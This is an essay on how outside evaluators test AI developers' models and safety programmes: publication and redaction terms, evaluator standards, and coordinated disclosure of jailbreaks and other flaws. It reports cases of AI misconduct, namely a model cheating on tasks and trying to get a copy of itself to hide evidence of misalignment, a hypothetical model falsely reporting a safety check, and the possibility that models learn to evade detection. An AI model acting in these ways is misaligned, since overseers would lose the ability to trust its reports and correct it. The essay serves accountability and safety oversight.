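At the end of 2025, X users began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok had made over the holidays and found that roughly half showed people in minimal clothing, including some who appeared to be children. xAI sent journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

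Outside researchers helped to show how large the problem was, but they were only part of the reason for the change. The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation two days before the second announcement, and several governments were threatening action. xAI corrected the fault under pressure that few testers can apply, and it never conceded that its critics had a point.

Anthropic has made quieter corrections to its arguments about risk. In February 2026 it published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one it received from Anthropic on 3 March. The same happened with the report on automated research, whose conclusion METR had found inadequately supported. METR published its original review beside an updated one, expected Anthropic to change the public report to match, and promised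 a further review if the changes affected its opinion. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what it objected to before Anthropic revised the text.

A developer can correct an argument more easily than a safety programme. Anthropic could answer some of METR's objections by rewriting a document, but to answer a complaint that its monitoring is too weak, it would have to build better monitoring.

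### METR's October review and Anthropic's reply

METR made a similar complaint in the autumn. Anthropic had published a new risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

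The two judgements are compatible. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That argument for low risk gets weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

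Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but let METR publish it on 20 October without redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, after the company commented, and changed none of their conclusions. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

METR continued to work with Anthropic and gained far more access. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, five days before the review came out, and had very likely seen a draft by then. Under the new terms, Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings, according to a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia, although it could still require narrow redactions. Anthropic had also promised stronger outside assessment the month before and signed the White House accord, so dropping METR over a bad review would have been embarrassing.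 Keeping METR still counts in Anthropic's favour, but it is weaker evidence of tolerance than it would have been without public scrutiny.

On 5 November METR published a separate and much deeper study of Anthropic, which had begun before the embedded assessment. Over about 11 weeks, its staff examined internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that this was largely because AI was helping with the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that they also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that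 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the evaluators had been completely free to reach them. He did not answer October's complaint about misalignment, but he promised Anthropic's own analysis of the speed of progress, along with new safety and security measures.

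This time Anthropic heavily redacted the full report of about 100 pages that METR had submitted. METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR liked. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He gave two reasons for the redactions: the material was commercially sensitive, and an exact account of what was speeding up the research might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

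The second reason is a good one for this material, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster, and a competitor could use a detailed answer. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, including its criticism of the risk report. But METR said the redactions had limited what it could say about the size of the acceleration as well as its causes. A more precise figure for how fast Anthropic is moving would not obviously help a rival catch up, but it might interest investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Nothing shows that this influenced the redactions, though outsiders can't rule it out without reading the passages Anthropic removed.

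## What do testers' contracts let them publish?

What testers may publish depends on terms they accept before they know what they will find. These include the NDA, the developer's review of the draft, and any special rules on unreleased models or conversations with staff. When Anthropic redacted METR's November study, METR could at least tell readers that most of its best evidence was missing, but testers do not always have that right.

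Publication terms vary widely among OpenAI's 2026 agreements with outside evaluators. The evaluators have described these terms in announcements and footnotes, which may leave out exceptions in the contracts.

### Approval before publication

A tester's NDA typically covers any non-public information the developer provides, and the developer will want to read any draft that uses it. How much the tester can publish depends heavily on whether the developer may remove only confidential details or may refuse permission altogether.

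METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

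OpenAI seems to have kept to the informal understanding, because it approved an unflattering post. METR had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR also reported that in some incidents OpenAI had shared with it, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Still, this is only one case, and METR's overall judgement was reassuring. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research, and it took OpenAI's detection of the misbehaviour as a good sign. OpenAI might have been less willing to approve a post concluding that the model was too dangerous to release.

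It is also odd that the communications team had a say. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, and engineers can check it for dangerous details, but a communications team's main concern is usually the company's reputation. The team may only have wanted to coordinate publication with the launch, but a written rule barring it from objecting to the conclusions would have removed the doubt.

METR accepted these terms because it thought developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that it was reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wanted to try out this kind of evaluation without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it meant the public had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

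### Redaction and disclosure of conditions

A developer with only a right of redaction can't stop a report, but it can have passages removed before publication. A right to disclosure of conditions lets the tester tell readers what access the developer gave or refused, what kind of material it redacted, and how this affected the report's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

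In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been redacted from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. The redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers had to take his word for that, but they knew which kinds of evidence they hadn't seen. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see exactly what the public would be missing.

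METR had less freedom to publish in the summer of 2026, when it and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, the two researchers examined the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found weaknesses. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, described the terms. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

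OpenAI did not use these terms to hide the result, since the public summary reported flaws in its system. But readers cannot tell whether a serious point was cut from the summary before publication. The terms are also bad for OpenAI. If it asked for few or no redactions, it deserves some credit, but METR and Redwood could not give it that credit on their own.

### Can OpenAI remove a finding because it is unfavourable?

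Apollo's agreement, announced in November 2026, gives the evaluators more freedom. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. One will cover whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control. The other will cover safety tests, the use of models inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Each report will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

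According to Apollo's own summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

A similar limit applies to what OpenAI may keep from Apollo. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company can refuse to share information if doing so is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could make the company look bad.

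The protection is limited because the strongest evidence against a model is often confidential for another reason. A transcript of misbehaviour during training, for example, may also show how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could leave Apollo's conclusion in the report but remove most of the supporting evidence without breaching the agreement. Apollo could tell readers that evidence was missing but could not show it to them. The word "simply" also leaves room for dispute over passages that are both confidential and embarrassing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes dispute resolution among its protocols, and how well that works may matter as much as the wording of the clause.

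Apollo soon used its right to describe its conditions. In early December, its head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account. An evaluator who could speak only in a final report would have had to wait months to raise the problem.

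### Models that outsiders cannot use

A developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, or may never release it. Outsiders can't check an evaluator's claims about such a model, so the evaluator's report may be the only independent account of it.

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model during its six-week pilot at OpenAI, which was due to begin in early December 2026. It will be able to read the model's raw chain of thought, but the agreement forbids it to publish any results related to internal-only models. The ban covers favourable results too, so OpenAI can't use the pilot to advertise an unreleased model.

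Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI reads it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That wording is broad, since nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Transluce's summary does not mention an explicit protection for unfavourable findings like Apollo's, but Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

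Under the agreement's strongest term, the complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, or it can approach the committee directly. Transluce knows whom to approach before it starts, whereas Labenz had to find a director through friends. The committee will also have Transluce's evidence in writing.

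### Conversations with staff

Embedded assessors can learn things from employees that they would not find in documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also said that none of the embedded assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could have seen what employees told one another.

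Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest people. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Formal conversations must be on record, and Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Transluce can likewise consult only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance.

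Before Apollo can publish what an employee says, OpenAI must also confirm the information in an official statement, called a formal attestation, or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule makes sense because an engineer may be wrong or may be talking about another team's work, and a casual remark should not be published as a fact about the company without a check. A formal statement also makes OpenAI answerable if the information turns out to be false. Apollo can report a refusal, so OpenAI can't secretly block the publication of what its employees say.

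The rule about unlisted employees is more worrying, because an employee who wants to warn an assessor about their own manager probably won't if the assessor must first tell the company. OpenAI needs to know which outsiders are discussing its secrets, and an employee may not know what an assessor has clearance to hear. But OpenAI could have allowed a confidential first conversation about safety concerns, limited to material already within the assessment's scope.

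### The agreements compared

OpenAI was the developer in all four arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What OpenAI can remove or block | What the tester can say about this | Other important terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A report approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Legally, conclusions about risk that rely on non-public information; informally, only confidential material | METR disclosed the approval process and OpenAI's right to block conclusions | METR can freely publish parts based only on public information |
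| METR and Redwood, July–August 2026, as reported by The Straits Times | A broad summary | Sensitive information | No right to disclose redactions independently | OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| Apollo, four-month pilot, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions | Information from employees needs attestation or independent confirmation |
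| Transluce, six-week pilot | One report, with results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined | No payment; unredacted findings go to a board committee, which also hears disputes |

### One finding under four sets of terms

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that OpenAI's engineers use a coding model that the company has not released. A tester reads a transcript in which the model falsely reports running a safety check. An approved engineer tells the tester that this has happened about a dozen times, and that the team knew and kept using the model. The finding is unfavourable and concerns an internal-only model, and the only evidence for its most serious part is the engineer's statement.

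Under the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI could legally block the whole finding because it would depend on non-public information. If OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, METR could publish the conclusion and a short description of the false claim, much as it described the incidents that OpenAI had shared. It is less clear that METR could publish the engineer's account, because OpenAI could easily regard a team's internal decisions as confidential. If OpenAI blocked everything, METR might only be able to hint at the finding by repeating its general warning about the company's legal rights.

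In the METR and Redwood exercise, the evaluators could have put the transcript and the engineer's account in the internal report. Whoever read that report at OpenAI would have seen the details, possibly including the managers of the team concerned. The public summary might have mentioned that an internal model sometimes misreported its work. But OpenAI could have redacted even that if it counted as sensitive. The evaluators could not have revealed the redaction on their own, so readers would not have known that anything was missing.

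Apollo could publish the conclusion that the model had made a false claim about a safety check during internal use. OpenAI could have the transcript removed as confidential, but Apollo could tell readers that the conclusion was based on evidence they couldn't see. To publish the figure of a dozen cases, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest to it or would have to find the other cases in the records itself. The team's decision to keep using the model would be harder to confirm, since there might be no record of it. If OpenAI refused to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal and say that it couldn't determine whether the team knew. Many readers would infer that the team did know, which gives OpenAI a reason to attest if the engineer is right. If the engineer had not been on the approved list, Apollo would have had to involve OpenAI before hearing the story.

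Transluce could publish none of this, because the model is internal-only. It could say that its agreement excluded such models and that the restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, which an attentive reader might take as a hint. It could also run the same test on a released model and publish that result if the fault appeared there too. But the Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings, with the transcript and any part of the engineer's account that Transluce had included. The directors could then ask the team why it had kept using the model.

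The public would learn most under Apollo's terms, but Transluce's are the only ones of the four known to guarantee that directors see everything. An agreement could easily include both provisions. Transluce's terms depend on a committee being willing to act, and if it did nothing, the public would be unlikely to find out.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on the terms they should accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped develop the standard. It groups the requirements into five categories and has explained how it meets each of them.

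The first heading is sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It discloses which versions it had access to, and says publicly if its access was too limited to assess something relevant.

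Under the second heading, conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. Under the third, analytic autonomy, it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they do not decide what the results mean.

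The fourth heading covers transparent methods and results. The report itself should state which tests SecureBio ran, which tools and settings it used, what the results were, and how long it had access to the model. If its access or resources were insufficient, the report should also explain how this likely affected SecureBio's judgement of the risk.

The fifth, on sensitive information, limits this openness. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone cause harm. To decide what is too dangerous to publish, it uses an established set of requests that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments, so the developer is not the only judge. Developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio does redact, it says whether the redaction materially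 affects its conclusions. The METR and Redwood terms fell short of this practice.

Requirement 5.4 of the standard obliges evaluators to have a public policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* meets it, but makes an exception for binding agreements. If an NDA prevents Transluce from following the policy, Transluce will try to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the contract allows. This exception is honest and probably unavoidable, but it means an evaluator that adopts the standard may still be unable to follow its usual practice. The evaluator still has to negotiate the right terms with each developer or turn down the work.

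Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's, as it did for GPT-5.5. It publishes separately so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A developer that summarises an outsider's work in its own launch document can choose a reassuring result and leave out the qualifications. SecureBio also issues corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind, which would be difficult if its findings appeared only in a document the developer controlled.

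SecureBio also keeps some information from developers, because full openness would damage its tests. It shows one set of test tasks to no outside organisation, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It reports results to developers as summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to do well on particular questions.

### What the restrictions protect

The security argument for restricting publication is strongest for dangerous details. A biosecurity report that explained exactly how a model helped with a pathogen could be more harmful than the model, because the model might have safeguards that the report would lack. Evaluators generally accept such restrictions, and SecureBio would withhold this material even if no contract required it.

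Trade secrets are a harder case. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Its protocols for the later pilots also include "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone can work for a competitor. These measures can stop an evaluator from copying files or changing employer too soon, but they don't keep secrets out of a published report, so OpenAI also needs some right to redact.

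Confidentiality also gets evaluators better access. OpenAI might well have refused to give METR raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation if METR could have published everything it received. METR will need more of this access in future. It warned that if later models show less misbehaviour, they may only have learned to evade detection, and that no one can rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

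These arguments justify removing evidence more than removing conclusions. A rival would learn a great deal from OpenAI's training data, but very little from the statement that a model sometimes lies about its work. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is therefore broader than it needs to be. OpenAI has a fair reason to hide how capable an unreleased model is, but that reason doesn't cover every finding about the model's behaviour.

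The case for stopping testers from mentioning redactions is weaker still. In a security report, the position of a missing passage might point an attacker towards an unfixed flaw. Testers could avoid this risk with a short delay, or by stating only in general terms that OpenAI had removed material and whether the removal affected the conclusions. Apollo and Transluce both obtained the right to make such statements only a few months after METR and Redwood had gone without it, so OpenAI evidently does not consider them an unacceptable security risk.

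## When should a tester tell the developer first, and when the public?

A contract may govern what a tester can publish, but many testers have no contract, and those who do may still be free to choose whom to tell first. Computer security researchers have faced this choice for decades, and most now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the company, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The practice works less well for flaws in AI models, and nobody designed it for criticism of a developer's whole safety programme.

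### How computer security handles a flaw

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) sets out the usual steps for reporting a software flaw. It was published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988. The finder sends the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report, checks it, decides how urgent it is, and makes and tests a patch. Then the company, the finder or both publish an advisory, and users install the patch. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in if the company doesn't reply, the two sides disagree, or the flaw affects many products.

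The finder often sets a deadline, because otherwise a company could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a company releases a patch in time, the team waits 30 days from the patch's release before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, although it may allow 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. The company gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 45 days, whether or not a patch exists.

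The security expert Bruce Schneier defended full disclosure, the practice of publishing all the details of a flaw, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He wrote that companies used to ignore private reports, and when researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". Companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published everything. Schneier explained that a flaw hurts customers more than the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, which publication makes more urgent. The opposing argument, from CERT/CC's guide, is that if users can do nothing to protect themselves, an announcement may help attackers until there is a fix.

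Schneier's history is good evidence that companies need pressure, but a deadline also puts pressure on them. In the same essay, he agreed that giving a company a head start was a good idea as long as the threat of full disclosure remained. Immediate publication makes most sense when attackers already know about the flaw or users can protect themselves without the company's help.

Project Zero has recently combined the two approaches. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the company, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of each report, but give no technical details. Companies once dismissed such announcements, but Project Zero's come with a fixed date for publishing the details.

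AI has made the usual 90-day deadline for publishing a software flaw look long. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argued that a finder can no longer assume nobody else has spotted the same flaw. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will generally allow 30 days for the more serious flaws its models find in other people's software and 45 for the rest. Shorter deadlines will help only if companies can also make patches faster. Melissa Hathaway, whose article Schneier (2026) introduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, called for sustained investment in automated repair.

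### Why AI flaws fit this routine badly

One flaw may affect many companies' models. CERT/CC faced an early version of this problem when it warned that specially designed inputs could fool AI systems trained by gradient descent, a very common method. The method's inventors couldn't fix other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Jailbreaks, too, often work on several developers' models. If a tester tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but telling a dozen makes a leak more likely. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that people hired to break into computer systems had rules about whom to tell and when, but that for AI flaws he just wrote a paper and put it online.

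There may also be no complete fix. A software patch can remove a bug, whereas retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quoted Google's explanation that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argued that fixes need not take long, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if they are right, a tester who promises to wait for a complete fix may wait forever. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't repair their copies.

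People can disagree about whether something is a flaw. A chatbot that reveals another customer's password has clearly failed, but it may be less clear whether a violent story is too detailed or medical advice too confident. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so a tester has to show how often the fault occurs.

Some AI flaws are dangerous to describe. The details of a software bug become much less useful to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but instructions for making a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the model has stopped giving them. With sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that few reporting systems offered any guidance about this.

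### A standard report for AI flaws

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Testers would fill in a standard report. Each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted anonymous reports and covered safety as well as security, and would promise not to sue testers who followed the programme's rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company and agency that needed it and set a suitable delay before publishing sensitive flaws.

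Tags could determine who receives each report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models, and a government agency subscribing to reports about cybersecurity.

The table below lists the main fields of the proposed report and fills them in for an invented and harmless flaw.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
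| System | Pippin 2, a household assistant with a memory that family members share; phone app, version 2.1 |
| Timestamps | Found on 3 March; tested again on 5 March; reported on 6 March |
| Description | The assistant reveals a surprise party to the person it is for |
| How to reproduce it | From one account, mention a surprise party for Sam on Saturday and ask the assistant to keep it secret. From Sam's account, ask what is happening on Saturday |
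| Policy violated | The developer's promise that the assistant will keep private anything a user marks as secret |
| Tags | Privacy; low severity; may affect other assistants with shared memory |
| How often it happens | 46 of 200 attempts, or 23% (95% confidence interval roughly 17% to 29%) |

The last row matters because one spoiled party might be a fluke, and the developer will need a figure to compare with after it changes the model. The "low severity" tag is debatable, since the same fault could reveal a medical appointment or someone's plan to leave a violent partner. A developer might also reply that people who share a memory should expect its contents to be shared, in which case the dispute would be about the policy rather than the evidence.

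FLARE-AI is a working attempt at such a system. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two forms included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. FLARE-AI has at most 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters who answer yes to the last question get directions to the proper authorities and cannot submit the material.

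When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. CERT/CC, one of the planned routes, will review the reports it gets and arrange disclosure with the affected developers if warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, but a coordinator that enforced deadlines would have to keep the reports somewhere.

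### What developers ask of people who report flaws

Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and only three companies accepted reports of them.

The largest developers have clear policies for ordinary security flaws in their websites and software. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish and encourages them to report the same flaw to other AI companies. But it asks them not to reveal a flaw in its own systems until it gives them written notice. In its *CVE assignment policy* (2025), OpenAI likewise asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, after which it will agree a timetable with them. Neither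 policy sets a date after which a researcher may publish an unfixed flaw.

Both companies allow themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic sets the deadlines described above, and it aims to involve an outside coordinator if it hears nothing for 15 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, but it lets OpenAI publish without the other company's consent if that company is unlikely to act or has not acted diligently. The comparison is fair because all four policies deal with ordinary software flaws. It is hard to see why the two companies shouldn't offer outside researchers terms similar to those they impose on others.

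OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for ordinary flaws don't cover jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that these two were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, this was a bounty programme with an NDA, and Anthropic required its consent for disclosure even after it had fixed the problem. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks lets anyone report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*).

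Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a tester outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem, because Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email. However, its policy excludes tests of its models, so its promise to acknowledge reports may not apply. Emailed reports can also go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

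### Who decides which findings count?

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its two new models with downloadable weights. It was interested in areas such as deception, deliberate underperformance on tests, and misuse of tools. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) praised the company for involving the public, but noted that the challenge did not emphasise familiar harms such as misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She also asked who decides what counts as evidence, and whether findings lead to changes or only to documents.

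A company that gives prizes can reasonably avoid paying repeatedly for the same discovery, but a rule that favours new flaws discards much of the evidence for programme criticism. A tester who shows that a two-year-old fault is still there has learned something important about how the developer handles reports, even though the fault isn't new. Roya Pakzad's finding that stereotypes from the GPT-4 tests persisted in later versions would have done badly in such a contest.

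Developers usually grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to give low grades, since they like to say that their models withstood outside attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public grading scale and an appeal to an independent expert. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and so would benefit, but the proposal is sensible. Anthropic has already published a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

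### What to publish and what to hold back

A tester can use selective disclosure, publishing the conclusions and methods but withholding details that could cause harm. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department responsible for the country's AI safety institute, recommends as much openness as possible by default. Evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous test material, attack methods that would help malicious users, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training models on them.

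ISED also suggests different levels of detail for different readers. The developer may need the full method of a jailbreak to fix it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public gets a general description, perhaps with artificial examples. The trusted bodies matter because readers can't check evidence they haven't seen, and somebody other than the tester and the developer should be able to say whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

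ISED gives misuse, safety and the validity of the test as reasons for withholding material, but not embarrassment to the developer or even trade secrets, although a contract may well protect those secrets.

Selective disclosure is a reasonable option for testers in Barton-Cooper's position. They shouldn't post the jailbreak, but after a fair wait they can give the full evidence to a government institute and say publicly that the model has a serious unfixed flaw, that they reported it on a certain date, and that they received no answer. The risk is that the announcement might encourage others to look for the flaw.

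### When the criticism is of the programme

If a tester says that a developer has no plan for controlling its next model, nobody can use that statement to carry out an attack, so the usual reason for delaying publication doesn't apply. But the criticism may rest on facts the tester learned in confidence, and sometimes the conclusion itself reveals those facts. For example, saying that a company has set no release conditions for a certain model reveals that the model exists.

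A tester still has good reasons to approach the developer first. The tester may be wrong, especially about plans the developer hasn't shared. Nathan Labenz, for example, didn't know how long OpenAI would hold GPT-4 back. Showing the developer a draft can correct such mistakes without weakening the criticism. CERT/CC also warns that surprises make a bad outcome more likely when people are already under stress.

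These reasons justify only a short delay, and only if somebody at the company will deal with the complaint. A developer may need months to improve its monitoring, but it doesn't need 90 days to read a criticism and point out any errors in it. Two or three weeks should usually be enough. The tester should allow less if the company is about to make the decision the criticism concerns, because a warning that a model needs more testing is much less useful after the model is released.

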